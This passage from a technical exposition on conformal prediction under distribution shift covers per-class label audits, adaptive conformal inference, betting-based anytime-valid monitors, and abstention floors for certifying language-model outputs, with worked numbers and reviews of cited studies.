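New labels remove the ambiguity that unlabelled data leave. Han and colleagues describe an audit that sets a threshold for each of K classes and guarantees, with probability at least 1−δ, that coverage is at least 1−α in every class. The guarantee requires correct labels and independent draws from the deployment data, but no assumption about the shift.

1. For each class, collect m new cases that truly belong to it, and compute their scores for that class.
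2. Allow each class a failure probability of δ/(2K).
3. Find the smallest rank k for which a binomial count, with m trials and success probability 1−α, reaches k or more with probability at most δ/(2K).
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. If no rank qualifies, set the threshold at infinity, so that every prediction set contains the class.

In the proof, a class's ideal threshold is the lowest one that would give it 1−α coverage. The audit's threshold can be too low only if at least k of the m scores fall below the ideal one. Each score does so with probability at most 1−α, so by the binomial calculation in step 3, the chance of this is at most δ/(2K). Summing over the K classes gives a chance of at most δ/2 that any threshold is too low. The other δ/2 bounds the chance that some threshold is much too high.

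The largest finite threshold available is the highest of the m scores, and it qualifies only if (1−α)^m ≤ δ/(2K). With 10 classes and α = δ = 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.005. The left-hand side is 0.0052 for 50 labels and 0.0046 for 51, so the audit needs at least 51 labels per class, or 510 in total, to set finite thresholds. Ordinary per-class thresholds become finite with nine labels per class, but they guarantee only average coverage.

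At the minimum size, the sets are much larger than necessary. The table gives the result for 10 classes and α = δ = 0.10, assuming no tied scores.

| New labels per class | Score used as the threshold | Average coverage of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None, so the class is always listed | 100% |
| 51 | Highest | 98.1% |
| 100 | 98th smallest | 97.0% |
| 200 | 191st smallest | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 925th smallest | 92.4% |

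With 1,000 labels per class, there is at least a 90% probability that coverage of all ten classes lies between 90% and about 94.5%. Halving the excess over 90% takes roughly four times as many labels.

In general, keeping every threshold within ε of its ideal value takes a number of labels per class proportional to log(K/δ)/ε², provided that scores are not too sparse near the ideal threshold. Han and colleagues also prove that no procedure can improve on this rate in general. When the failure probability is held constant and the number of labels per class is fixed in advance, the total number of labels needed is at least proportional to K log K/ε².

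The proof of the lower limit again uses a pair of deployment distributions. They have the same inputs, but their ideal thresholds are more than 2ε apart, so any procedure that finds accurate thresholds can also tell the two distributions apart. Because their labels differ only slightly, this takes about 1/ε² labels, much as detecting a slight bias in a coin takes many flips. The factor log K arises because the procedure has to be right about every class at once.

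The number of labels needed per class grows only logarithmically with the number of classes. At δ = 0.05, a finite threshold needs 74 labels per class with 60 classes and 91 with 345. The total still grows quickly, to about 31,400 labels for 345 classes. Rare classes increase the total further if the user can't choose which cases to label. When a disease affects 1% of patients, finding 51 cases takes about 5,100 random patients on average. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 31,400 random cases left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

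A few fresh labels can also do worse than many old ones. In the action-recognition test with new people, thresholds from the old data, which had about 334 labels per class, gave 79.3% coverage in the weakest tenth of classes. Ordinary thresholds from 19 new labels per class gave 75.7% coverage with larger sets, and about 42 new labels per class were needed to match the old data. With 149 new labels per class, the audit's stronger guarantee required sets 2.25 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds.

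A user who needs only overall coverage can use far fewer labels. At α = δ = 0.10, a single finite threshold with a high-probability guarantee needs only 22. The drawback is lower coverage on difficult cases. In a five-class simulation in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, three procedures with 200 calibration labels had overall coverage between 89.8% and 90.4%, but only 73% to 79% on the harder cases.

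The user also has to fix the size of the audit without looking at the scores. The rank k in step 3 depends only on m, α, δ and K, and the binomial calculation is wrong if m depends on the results. A hospital that keeps confirming diagnoses until the thresholds look low enough loses the guarantee, even if every label is fresh and correct.

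## Updating the threshold as errors are observed

A threshold set by an audit is based on the data that the audit labeled, and it can stop being valid as soon as the data change again. Some systems keep receiving new labels. For example, a hospital eventually confirms most of its diagnoses, and a forecaster learns tomorrow whether today's interval was right. In these systems, the user can adjust the threshold after every case, and a simple adjustment rule controls the long-run error rate under any shift.

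### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the conformal threshold but vary the error level at which they compute it. Let αₜ be the level for case t. The hospital computes the threshold for that level, learns whether the prediction set missed the true diagnosis, and sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which raises the next threshold and enlarges the next set. With α = 0.10, a miss lowers the level by 0.9γ and a covered case raises it by 0.1γ, so nine covered cases cancel one miss.

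The table follows five patients with 99 calibration cases and a large step size of 0.05.

| Patient | Level | Threshold | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest score | Missed | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th smallest score | Missed | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | Highest score | Covered | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | Highest score | Missed | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Infinite | Covered | −0.025 |

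After three misses in four patients, the level is too low for any finite threshold, so patients 5 to 12 get a list of every diagnosis. The threshold becomes finite again at patient 13.

The proof that the average error approaches α takes two steps. Adding up the updates over T cases cancels all the intermediate levels and leaves

(number of misses) − αT = (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/γ.

The level also stays between −γ and 1+γ. When it is below 0, every set contains every diagnosis, so nothing is missed and the level rises. When it is above 1, every set is empty, so every case is a miss and the level falls. No step is larger than γ, so the level can't go more than γ below 0 or above 1. The right-hand side is therefore bounded as T grows.

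Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α = 0.10, the number of misses can exceed αT by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the system runs. The error rate is therefore at most 12.1% over 1,000 cases and 10.21% over 10,000. The number of misses can also fall below αT, by up to 181. These limits hold however the data arise, including under concept shift, after a change of model, and even if an opponent picks each case after seeing the threshold. Likelihood-ratio weights, by comparison, correct only the kind of shift they are designed for.

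### What an average over time allows

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the stream. A rule could meet a 10% error target by listing every diagnosis for nine out of every ten patients and none for the tenth, even though the full lists would be useless and the empty one wrong.

Adaptive conformal inference can come close to this if the step size γ is too large. With γ = 1, a single miss moves the level from 0.10 to −0.80, and the prediction sets for the next nine patients contain every diagnosis. A small step size avoids such swings but reacts slowly. When the hospital's share of hard cases jumps from 10% to 50%, its error rate rises to 30%, and the right level falls to about 0.03. With γ = 0.005, the level at first drops by about 0.001 per patient, so it takes well over 70 patients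 to reach 0.03, and the error rate is too high until then.

Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off for an environment that moves randomly between a set of states. If the exactly right level changes by an average of d per case, then in the ideal case the average squared gap between the true error probability and α is at most about d/γ + γ/2. This bound is smallest at γ = √(2d), so their γ of 0.005 minimises it when the right level moves by an average of 0.0000125 per case. Even then, the theorem only limits the typical gap to about seven percentage points, so it guarantees little for any one patient.

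The measured results were better than that. One test was to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% coverage target. On four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Another test was to predict Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 US counties in 2020, with the counties ordered from east to west to imitate election night. Coverage at a fixed level dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%.

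The choice of score strongly affected these local results. In the stock experiment, Gibbs and Candès divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility, which kept the scores on a similar scale in calm and turbulent years. When they used the undivided error, coverage swung much further from 90%, although the long-run limit is the same for both scores.

Later methods address the local problem. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès introduce DtACI, which tunes the step size during use, so the user does not need to know in advance how fast the data change. DtACI is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed level in every time window of a chosen length. This limits how long a bad stretch can last, but useless and overconfident sets can still alternate within a window.

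### Weighting past prompts by similarity

A chatbot operator could also try to react faster by choosing better calibration data for each prompt. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, or uses the most recent prompts when none are similar, and then applies the same update to the level.

Long-run coverage converges to the same limit for any weights. The proof above requires only that the threshold be infinite when the level is below 0 and exclude everything when the level is above 1, and weights don't change either fact. A paper that reports only long-run coverage therefore hasn't tested whether its weighting scheme is any good.

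Opoku and Banahene instead compared methods with equally tight thresholds by their error rates just after a shift. Their baseline was adaptive conformal inference calibrated on a window of recent prompts, and they tried many window lengths. They used simulated streams and real outputs from small models, such as answers to MMLU questions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The weighted method's error rate after a shift was always within 0.55 percentage points of the baseline's. DtACI matched or beat it in most settings, and they found no consistent gain in tests designed in advance to favour the weights.

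The weights did spare the operator from choosing a window, and the method performed about as well as it did with a middling choice. Wang and colleagues found a larger benefit from similarity weights, but they compared them with a fixed threshold. A threshold that updates after every case already corrects much of what the weights would correct.

### Certifying a threshold by betting

Adaptive conformal inference gives answers while it is still learning, so it makes errors along the way. An operator who can't accept those errors may prefer to withhold answers until there is enough evidence that a threshold is safe. Each case adds evidence, so the operator will want to check repeatedly. Ordinary confidence bounds, including the audit's, aren't valid under repeated checking. *Anytime-valid* methods let the operator check after every case.

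Anytime-valid tests work like a series of bets. To show that the error rate at a threshold is below 10%, the operator starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that it is at least 10%. The stake is multiplied by 1.05 after each right answer and by 0.55 after each wrong one. If the true error rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the error rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ in either case is at most δ. The operator can therefore certify the threshold when the stake reaches 10, with a failure probability of at most 10%, no matter how many times the results have been checked.

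With these bets, certification takes 48 right answers in a row, and each mistake cancels the gain from about 12 right answers. The largest permitted bet would require only 22 in a row, the same number as the exact binomial bound at a fixed sample size, but one mistake would then reduce the stake to zero.

A monitor for a real system runs one such game for each candidate threshold and splits δ among them. It uses the most permissive threshold that has passed, and it withholds all answers until a threshold passes.

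### How much a system has to withhold

Some targets are out of reach for any threshold that does not withhold a great deal. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the minimum. Let μ be the error rate the model would have if it answered everything, and let p be the share of cases it answers. The errors fall into two groups:

- Among the answered cases, the errors make up at most αp of all cases, because the target allows no more.
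- Among the withheld cases, they make up at most 1 − p of all cases, because at worst every withheld answer is wrong.

Therefore μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Solving for p gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the target error rate among the answers it gives is 10%. It has to withhold at least a third of its answers. Even if it withholds 333 answers and all of them are wrong, 67 errors remain among the other 667, or about 10%.

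Only a perfect score reaches this floor, and if the score is unrelated to correctness, the system still can't answer anything. The floor also changes with the deployment data, so the user has to measure μ on that data. With 1,000 labelled cases and a failure probability of 10% split between the two guarantees, Kotte subtracts about 4 percentage points from the estimated floor to allow for chance. With 100 cases, the same formula subtracts about 14 points.

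Kotte computed the floor for six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets for finding names in text, answering questions, and extracting data into a fixed format. With a 10% target, the floor averaged across five of the models was 38% on trivia questions and 78% on questions people typed into Google. Only the extraction task had a base error below 10%. A better model lowers the floor. For finding names in news articles, it fell from 36% with a 3-billion-parameter model to 16% with the 72-billion-parameter one.

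### Adaptive thresholds on language-model outputs

To simulate gradual drift, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Fixed thresholds exceeded the error target in 15 of 25 settings (60%), while adaptive thresholds exceeded it in only one (4%). When Kotte instead repeated difficult cases up to three times in the test data, the share of settings over the target rose from 8% to 56% with fixed thresholds but stayed below 12% with adaptive thresholds.

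The drift was mild and partly artificial. The news articles were in order of publication, but the trivia questions were ordered by source document and the multiple-choice questions by subject. These figures also come from what Kotte calls the original run. According to the paper, an early version of the code searched for thresholds without properly correcting for trying many, so the fixed thresholds may have been too loose.

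The harder test moved thresholds from one dataset to another, for example from news articles to social media posts. The target was still 10%, and the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, and so did adaptive thresholds with each of the seven step sizes that Kotte tried. In each group, the two runs that met the target withheld nearly everything.

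These 14 violations are weaker evidence about adaptive thresholds than they seem. Kotte's printed update moves the threshold the wrong way. It loosens the threshold after a wrong answer, so the system answers more, and tightens it after a right or withheld answer. Judging by the results, the code seems to have done the same. In eight of the 16 runs, the adaptive rule withheld at most 10% of the cases, although the models were wrong on 45% to 75% of them. For the smallest model on Few-NERD, a set of Wikipedia texts, about 62% of all cases ended in a wrong answer. By the cancellation argument, correcting the sign should have kept this figure below about 25%. If the drift experiment used the same code, its good result is hard to explain.

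Kotte's rule would have missed the target even with the sign reversed. It counts withheld cases as error-free, so it steers errors towards 10% of all cases. A system that answers half of its cases can then be wrong on 20% of its answers.

Kotte also built an anytime-valid monitor. It keeps a running average of errors for each threshold, adds a safety margin that holds at every moment, and answers only where the total is below the target. It receives the correct label for every case, whether the system answered or not. On the same 16 transfers it had no violations, but it never answered. The minimum abstention rates ranged from 33% to 83%, so a perfect score would have let it answer between 17% and 67% of cases.

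On easier streams, the monitor did release outputs. With a 10% error target, it released 65% of one model's data extractions, none of them wrong. With a 40% target, it released 97% of the outputs on names in news articles, and 26% of those were wrong. The model's base error rate on that task was about 26%, so releasing everything would also have met the target.

### Labels on answered cases only

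Many systems receive feedback only on the answers they give. For example, a doctor who receives no diagnosis from a system cannot report that it was wrong. Suppose such a system uses scores from 0 to 1, answers when the score is at or below a threshold that starts at 0.80, and adds 0.01 × (0.10 − err) to the threshold after each answer, where err is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 otherwise. By the cancellation argument, it can give at most about 81 wrong answers beyond the 10% it is allowed.

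If a shift leaves the model wrong half the time and makes its scores useless, the threshold falls by 0.004 per answer on average. After about 200 answers, roughly 100 of them wrong, the threshold is below every score and the system stops answering. The system then receives no labels, so it cannot discover that conditions have improved. It can restart only by answering some cases without evidence that this is safe.

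The practical reason a monitor needs labels on withheld cases too is that they let the operator gather that evidence before releasing anything. Kotte also gives a formal argument. Suppose a procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error rate among its answers never exceeds α. An adversary can make the first released answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. A procedure with this guarantee must therefore almost never answer.

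However, the argument also applies to a monitor that receives every label, because the label always arrives after the decision to answer. Suppose the opponent makes every released answer wrong and every withheld answer right. After each wrong answer, the monitor stops answering until 10 to 20 right but withheld answers bring its running average back under the limit. It then releases another wrong answer. The average over all cases at that threshold stays within the target, as Kotte's theorem guarantees, but every answer that a user receives is wrong.

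Few real environments react to the monitor in this way, but a sudden failure is realistic. With one threshold and α = δ = 0.10, Kotte's formula requires 212 cases without an error before the monitor releases its first answer. If the model is right on 1,000 cases and is wrong on every case after that, the monitor releases about 60 wrong answers in a row before it stops. Full labels shorten a sudden failure but can't prevent it.

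### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a monitor for language models, such as a hospital's question-answering assistant, that a single organisation runs on its own data. An automatic check, such as a rule about drug doses, marks every output as passed or failed. The method runs a betting game for each of 15 candidate thresholds and uses the most permissive threshold that has won.

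Besides accurate checks, the guarantee requires that stricter thresholds have lower error rates and that a threshold that is safe once stays safe. The standard version never withdraws a certificate, so if the model deteriorates, the system keeps answering at a threshold that is no longer safe. Another version restarts all the betting games at fixed intervals, and after each restart the system needs about 100 to 400 cases before it can answer again. The betting argument by itself therefore handles continuous checking but not distribution shift.

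On eight benchmarks from medicine, law, finance and other fields, the error rate among the answers never exceeded its target in any of 480 streams, but the method withheld many answers. On medical exam questions, for example, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time. Meeting a 20% target required withholding at least about 14% of answers, but the method withheld 61%, and the error rate among the rest was 11.4%. In another test, Khosravi and Huo retrained the model on its own successful answers between rounds. The error rate stayed within its target in all 100 streams, and the system answered at least half of the questions in each of the five set-ups.

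They then stress-tested the methods by sorting the medical questions and a set of school mathematics problems by score and reordering them in 16 ways that break exchangeability, with ten streams for each. In the table, a stream counts as a violation if the error rate among its answers exceeded the target at any point.

| Method | Streams with a violation (of 160) | Orderings with no answers (of 16) | Highest final error rate |
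|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 11.4% |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 | 14.6% |
| Learn then Test | 40 | 10 | 31.8% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 | 23.2% |
| Fixed threshold | 136 | 0 | 19.2% |
| Answer everything | 160 | 0 | 31.5% |

Khosravi and Huo describe their method as the only one of ten that stays within the limit and keeps answering in every setting. But in their own results for the reordered streams, it gave no answers in nine of the 16 orderings. It still did better than conformal risk control, which refused just as often and had 36 violations.

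The violation count is a harsh measure of adaptive conformal inference. The method steers the average error over all cases towards the target, so its running error rate will often be slightly above the target, and a single moment above it counts as a violation. The final error rate of 23.2% is more informative, but the method does not guarantee a limit on the error rate among answers. The reordered streams contain only questions from the original pool, so they test changes in the mix and order of questions but not new kinds of question.

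### Late, missing and expensive labels

All these methods assume that each label arrives promptly. Gibbs and Candès list delayed labels as an open problem for their method, but the cancellation argument gives a rough estimate of the effect. If each label arrives D cases late, the level can't react in the meantime, and in the worst case the system misses all D cases. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the limit on excess misses grows from 21 to about 21 + 0.9D. For a hospital that sees 30 patients a day and needs 60 days to confirm a diagnosis, D is 1,800 and the limit is about 1,640 excess misses. The long-run average still reaches its target, but only after many thousands of patients.

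Delayed labels affect the betting method differently. Khosravi and Huo queue the unchecked cases and update the games when the results arrive. This slows certification, and the system withholds answers in the meantime. But if a certified threshold becomes unsafe during the delay, the system keeps using it.

If the organisation checks only the answers it releases, the games for looser thresholds stop, and the system can't become more permissive. Checking a random sample of all cases, including withheld ones, avoids this. Khosravi and Huo show that if the organisation checks one case in ten, the expected time to certify a threshold grows at most tenfold, so certification needs about as many labels as before. The same sampling works for adaptive conformal inference if the level changes only after a labelled case. The limit of 21 excess misses then applies to the labelled cases, or about 210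 among all cases if one in ten has a label.

The sample has to be random, as in an archive. If the hospital confirms only easy diagnoses, the level rises until the sets miss 10% of the easy cases instead of 5%, and they miss more of the hard cases than before.

When continuously labelling even a random sample is too expensive, the user can buy labels in batches. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. Whenever a labelled batch arrives from a new kind of data, they certify a separate threshold for it with Learn then Test. They also tried giving each unlabelled input the threshold for the kind of data it most resembled, but this changed the results little.

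Before any new labels arrived, when no guarantee applied, the error rate with their certified threshold exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests under shift, compared with 9 to 14 for conformal prediction sets. Unlabelled data can still help decide when to pay for a batch of labels. In experiments by Saeed and colleagues, a test on the mix of predicted labels in each window of 50 cases detected 95% to 99% of the changes in label frequency that detectors based on confidence or on the inputs missed. After an alarm, their system uses its strictest threshold until someone has labelled new cases.
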